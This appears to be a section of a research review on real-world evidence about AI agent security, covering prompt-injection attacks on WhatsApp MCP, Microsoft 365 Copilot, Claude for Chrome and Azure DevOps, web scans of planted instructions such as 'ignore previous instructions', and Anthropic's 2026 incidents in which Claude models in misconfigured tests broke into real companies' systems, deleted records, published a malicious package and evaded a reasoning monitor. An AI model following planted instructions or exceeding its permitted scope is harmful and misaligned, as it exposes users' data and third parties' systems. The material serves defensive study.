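Evidence from systems in everyday use consists of reports of particular failures and counts of attempted attacks, whereas laboratory tests and developers' comparisons use requests, tools and attacks that somebody chose. Many of the published failures are flaws that security researchers found and demonstrated themselves, so the harm was only potential. An important exception is a group of incidents from 2026 in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

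### A WhatsApp tool and a hostile server

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an assistant that uses two MCP servers. One was a genuine server that let the assistant read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The attacker ran the other, which offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The attack had three steps:

1. When the user installed the second server, its tool had a harmless description, which the user approved.
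2. The next time the server started, it supplied a new description with instructions about the WhatsApp tool. Applications did not notify users of such changes.
3. When the user asked the assistant to send a message, the assistant sent it to the attacker's number and included the user's chat history.

As in MCPTox, the poisoned tool never had to run, so isolating the hostile server would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the assistant had access to the decrypted messages.

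The user had to approve the outgoing message, but the approval box showed a bare phone number and what looked like a short greeting, with the stolen chats outside the visible part of the box. Confirmation can therefore fail even without prompt fatigue, because an attentive user can approve a harmful call if the software shows only part of it.

A second version of the attack used a WhatsApp message instead of a hostile server. Anyone who knew the user's number could send a message containing instructions, which the model would read when the assistant listed recent chats. In the test, the assistant then leaked the user's contacts. Invariant Labs found this version slightly harder and had to make the message resemble part of the tool's normal output. Invariant Labs suggested that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, perhaps because of training on an instruction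 hierarchy. Later benchmark results from Sakib and colleagues suggest that this varies between models, since some of the models they tested were much weaker against attacks in tool results.

Both attacks were demonstrations, and nobody lost any data. Invariant Labs announced no fix, but an application could reduce the risk by asking for approval again whenever a description changes and by showing each message in full. The company advertises its own security software for agents in the same post, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger but casts little doubt on whether the attacks worked.

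### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's internal data and outside sources. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw they named EchoLeak, which let an outsider steal some of the internal data by sending a single email. The attacker needed no account with the company, and the recipient did not have to click on anything.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes the attack as a chain of bypasses. The email got past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect prompt injections, and then past a safeguard that removed links from the assistant's output. Adaptive attacks defeated similar filters in the laboratory.

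Willison (2025) considers EchoLeak an extended version of attacks, already seen in a dozen products, that send private data out in the address of a link. Willison attributes these attacks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. An assistant with all three can have this weakness whichever model it uses.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could have exposed any data in Copilot's context. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, so Copilot remained vulnerable for about four months after that report. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reports that Microsoft says no attacker obtained sensitive user data. Microsoft is best placed to know this, but outsiders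 cannot check it.

### Two flaws disclosed in July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that each broke AI agents in a different way within about ten days. One of the flaws was in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude use websites where the user is already signed in.

Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could start certain tasks in the Claude extension. The Hacker News (2026) examined the Claude extension's code and confirmed the flaw. After an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed, Anthropic had limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so they could no longer give Claude their own instructions. But three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar, and the Claude extension didn't check that a person had clicked to start them.

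The attack requires a hostile extension that can already run code on Claude's website. Manifold showed that such an extension could start a task, but did not show that an attacker could collect what Claude read. By default, Claude still had to ask for approval before reading anything, but users who had switched on "Act without asking" were not asked. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default setting and 9.6 with approval switched off.

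Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News found the same code in the version released on 7 July and reported that there was still no patch on 14 July. Even so, limiting outsiders to nine tasks had greatly reduced what they could do.

Manifold classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, but it is closer to the confused deputy problem described earlier, because the attacker fakes a click and supplies no text. The flaw appeared whether the extension ran Opus, Sonnet or Fable, so training the model better would not have removed it. This supports the part of Meta's claim about how developers build tools into a product.

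Another flaw affected Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service that software teams use to manage their code. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) explains that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request, a proposed change to a program. A developer's coding agent would read the instructions while reviewing the change, and could then look up sensitive information using the developer's permissions. The reviewer might see nothing unusual. Such an agent is meant to read pull requests, so a company can't avoid the risk by keeping the agent away from them.

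### Claude models in real outside systems

Anthropic's disclosures from July to September 2026 describe actual harm that occurred without anyone planting instructions to cause it. Anthropic found the three incidents reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, it added a fourth incident and changed its explanation of what had gone wrong.

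All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a secret. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the internet connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems Claude could attack. The models had received safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to released products.

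| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
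| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package about an hour after it appeared on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. It could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic has since added monitoring, strengthened the isolation of its test environments and set stricter requirements for outside testers.

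In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the models had been told they had no internet access and so mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, by continuing to pursue the task even when it could cause harm. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

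The new judgement rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from a point in the original run and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown individual tool results from the incident without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

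The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Clues that an attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the research model had decided to stop its attack. But when Anthropic reran that model from the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so its original decision to stop may have been due to chance.

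Anthropic tested an offline monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Software that checks actions as they happen did better. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The automatic check on actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three.

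Anthropic believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents. That supports using fixed limits outside the model, although the failed isolation was itself meant to be such a limit. Rules that set these limits can also be hard to write correctly. For example, if the testers had written a rule permitting attacks on the fictional company's domain name, it might have allowed Opus 4.7 to attack the real company with a matching name.

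The number of incidents is a poor measure of how the models behave in such situations. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity, but most of those runs probably never gave a model both an instruction to attack and an open internet connection. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real environment could be lower.

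Anthropic does not expect this behaviour in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, but it has also given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for an investigation. Other incidents have occurred without a misconfiguration. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5, which had deliberately been given internet access, took unauthorised actions.

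### Planted instructions on the public web

Attempted attacks are easier to count on public web pages than in private mailboxes. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, which regularly copies a large part of the web. Their sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

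Researchers searched web pages for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches. Many were in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were genuine instructions to AI systems. These appeared on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about 8 pages per million.

Two services that scan computers on the internet brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues used these services specifically to find more examples, so only the Common Crawl figures are useful for estimating a rate. They sorted all the instructions by apparent purpose, and some had more than one:

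| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 of these instructions were attempts to steal data. Nine requested the system message and four requested other secrets. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database, and appear in the table under disruption.

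Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but their host counts imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had instructions of both kinds (1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042). Many site owners who tell an AI system to write random numbers are therefore probably trying to keep it from copying their pages. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had written 81% of the instructions, and users' comments accounted for less than 2%.

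The instructions also came from fewer independent authors than their number suggests, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. One request to tell a story appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. About 87% of the instructions were invisible to a person reading the page. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a website sends with a page, which many agents may never show to the model.

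In a study published in April 2026, Google also searched Common Crawl for common phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each match, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to improve a business's standing in AI answers, and instructions meant to keep AI away. One site directed AI systems to a page that never finished loading. Google found few attempts at data theft and little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published.

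The number of instructions Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This suggests growing interest, but Google did not publish the underlying counts. The monthly archives vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, so some of the rise could come from a larger archive unless Google adjusted for size. Three months is also too short to establish a lasting trend.

Security companies have published similar observations. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers findings from Google and the security vendor Forcepoint. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, draws on internet traffic data. According to Khodayari and colleagues, it describes cases with better-disguised instructions but doesn't estimate how common they are on the web. Such reports are useful for finding new techniques, but they reveal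 little about the typical risk because a vendor sees only part of the internet and tends to publish the most striking cases.

### How models respond to real planted instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these instructions work. They chose 100 different instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats: plain text, HTML (the page's code), the complete response from the website, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. People checked all 5,200 answers.

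The models followed the planted instruction in 81 cases, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for the small open models and 0.6% for the two closed ones. The models complied in 3.9% of cases when given plain text, 1.1% when given HTML or snapshots, and 0.2% when given the complete response. Plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, such as tiny type or a comment marker, so the model has fewer cues for rejecting it. Two products that use the same model could therefore differ in safety if only one converts web pages to plain text first.

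Some of the compliance rates are low partly because models failed to produce a usable answer. This happened in 20.3% of cases with HTML and 25.8% with complete responses, which were too long for some models. Excluding these failures raises the HTML compliance rate only slightly, to about 1.4%. The plain-text rate may also be too low. Converting a page to text normally drops its headers and hidden comments, so some of the instructions may never have reached the model.

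The closed models pointed out the planted text in 25.1% of their answers, and the small models did so in 4.8%. In six cases, a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

This experiment shows how models respond to text that people have put on the web, most of which was not written with a particular agent in mind. The models only wrote summaries, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would have sent an email or deleted a file.

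### Missing denominators and silent failures

A case report can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. To estimate the rate of EchoLeak attacks, for instance, we would need to know how many malicious emails reached Copilot and how many of them worked. The number of disclosures is a poor measure of that rate because it depends on how many researchers are looking and which products they choose. Four disclosures in ten days may mean that agents became less safe, or only that more people were testing them.

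Web scans can measure the share of pages that contain attempted attacks, but not how many attacks succeed. They also miss some attacks. A search for known phrases can't find unfamiliar wording, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss instructions that are disguised or not in English. A website can also show an instruction only to certain AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. Common Crawl excludes most social media and anything behind a login, and it would not contain the emails, chat messages and pull requests used in the cases above.

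Successful attacks may leave little evidence, so a company could have data stolen and never know to report it. Microsoft describes how a poisoned tool description could make a finance agent send invoice records to an attacker while it answers an analyst's question. The analyst gets a normal answer, the agent is permitted to make each call, and the default settings may raise no alert. Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern, not a known theft.

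Even careful searches can miss failures. Anthropic had complete records of its own tests, but it missed the January incident in its first review because the review left out some relevant transcripts. It found the incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A company that connects an outside model to its own tools may keep much poorer records, or no record of the model's reasoning.

### Comparison with laboratory attack rates

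Instructions found on the web succeed much less often than those in most attack benchmarks. The two closed models followed 0.6% of them, whereas AgentDojo's best single attack succeeded against GPT-4o nearly half the time. Crude wording explains only part of the difference. In NetInjectBench, crude commands succeeded in about two thirds of runs against small models, while the small models in the web experiment followed only 8% of planted instructions even in plain text. NetInjectBench's instructions were written for the agent's particular job, and its agents had tools that could carry them out.

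The two kinds of rate also measure different things. An agent that read pages at random from Khodayari and colleagues' sample would find a planted instruction about once in 124,000 pages. If it followed 0.6% of these instructions, it would follow one about every 20 million pages, and the usual result would be a spoiled summary. At most 10 pages in the sample contained instructions meant to steal data. These figures suggest that the risk is low for an agent that browses harmless pages without access to private information.

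The rarity of planted instructions on the web does not protect a company that an attacker has targeted, because the attacker can email the company's assistant directly. Success rates from contests and adaptive attacks are more relevant here because they measure what skilled people can achieve against a particular system. EchoLeak and the WhatsApp demonstration show that such attacks can work on real products, but neither came with a success rate to compare with benchmarks.

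Field evidence also suggests that laboratory tests can miss risks. In its pre-release tests, Anthropic had not found misalignment as severe as that in the 2026 incidents. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added such a test and thinks other gaps probably remain.
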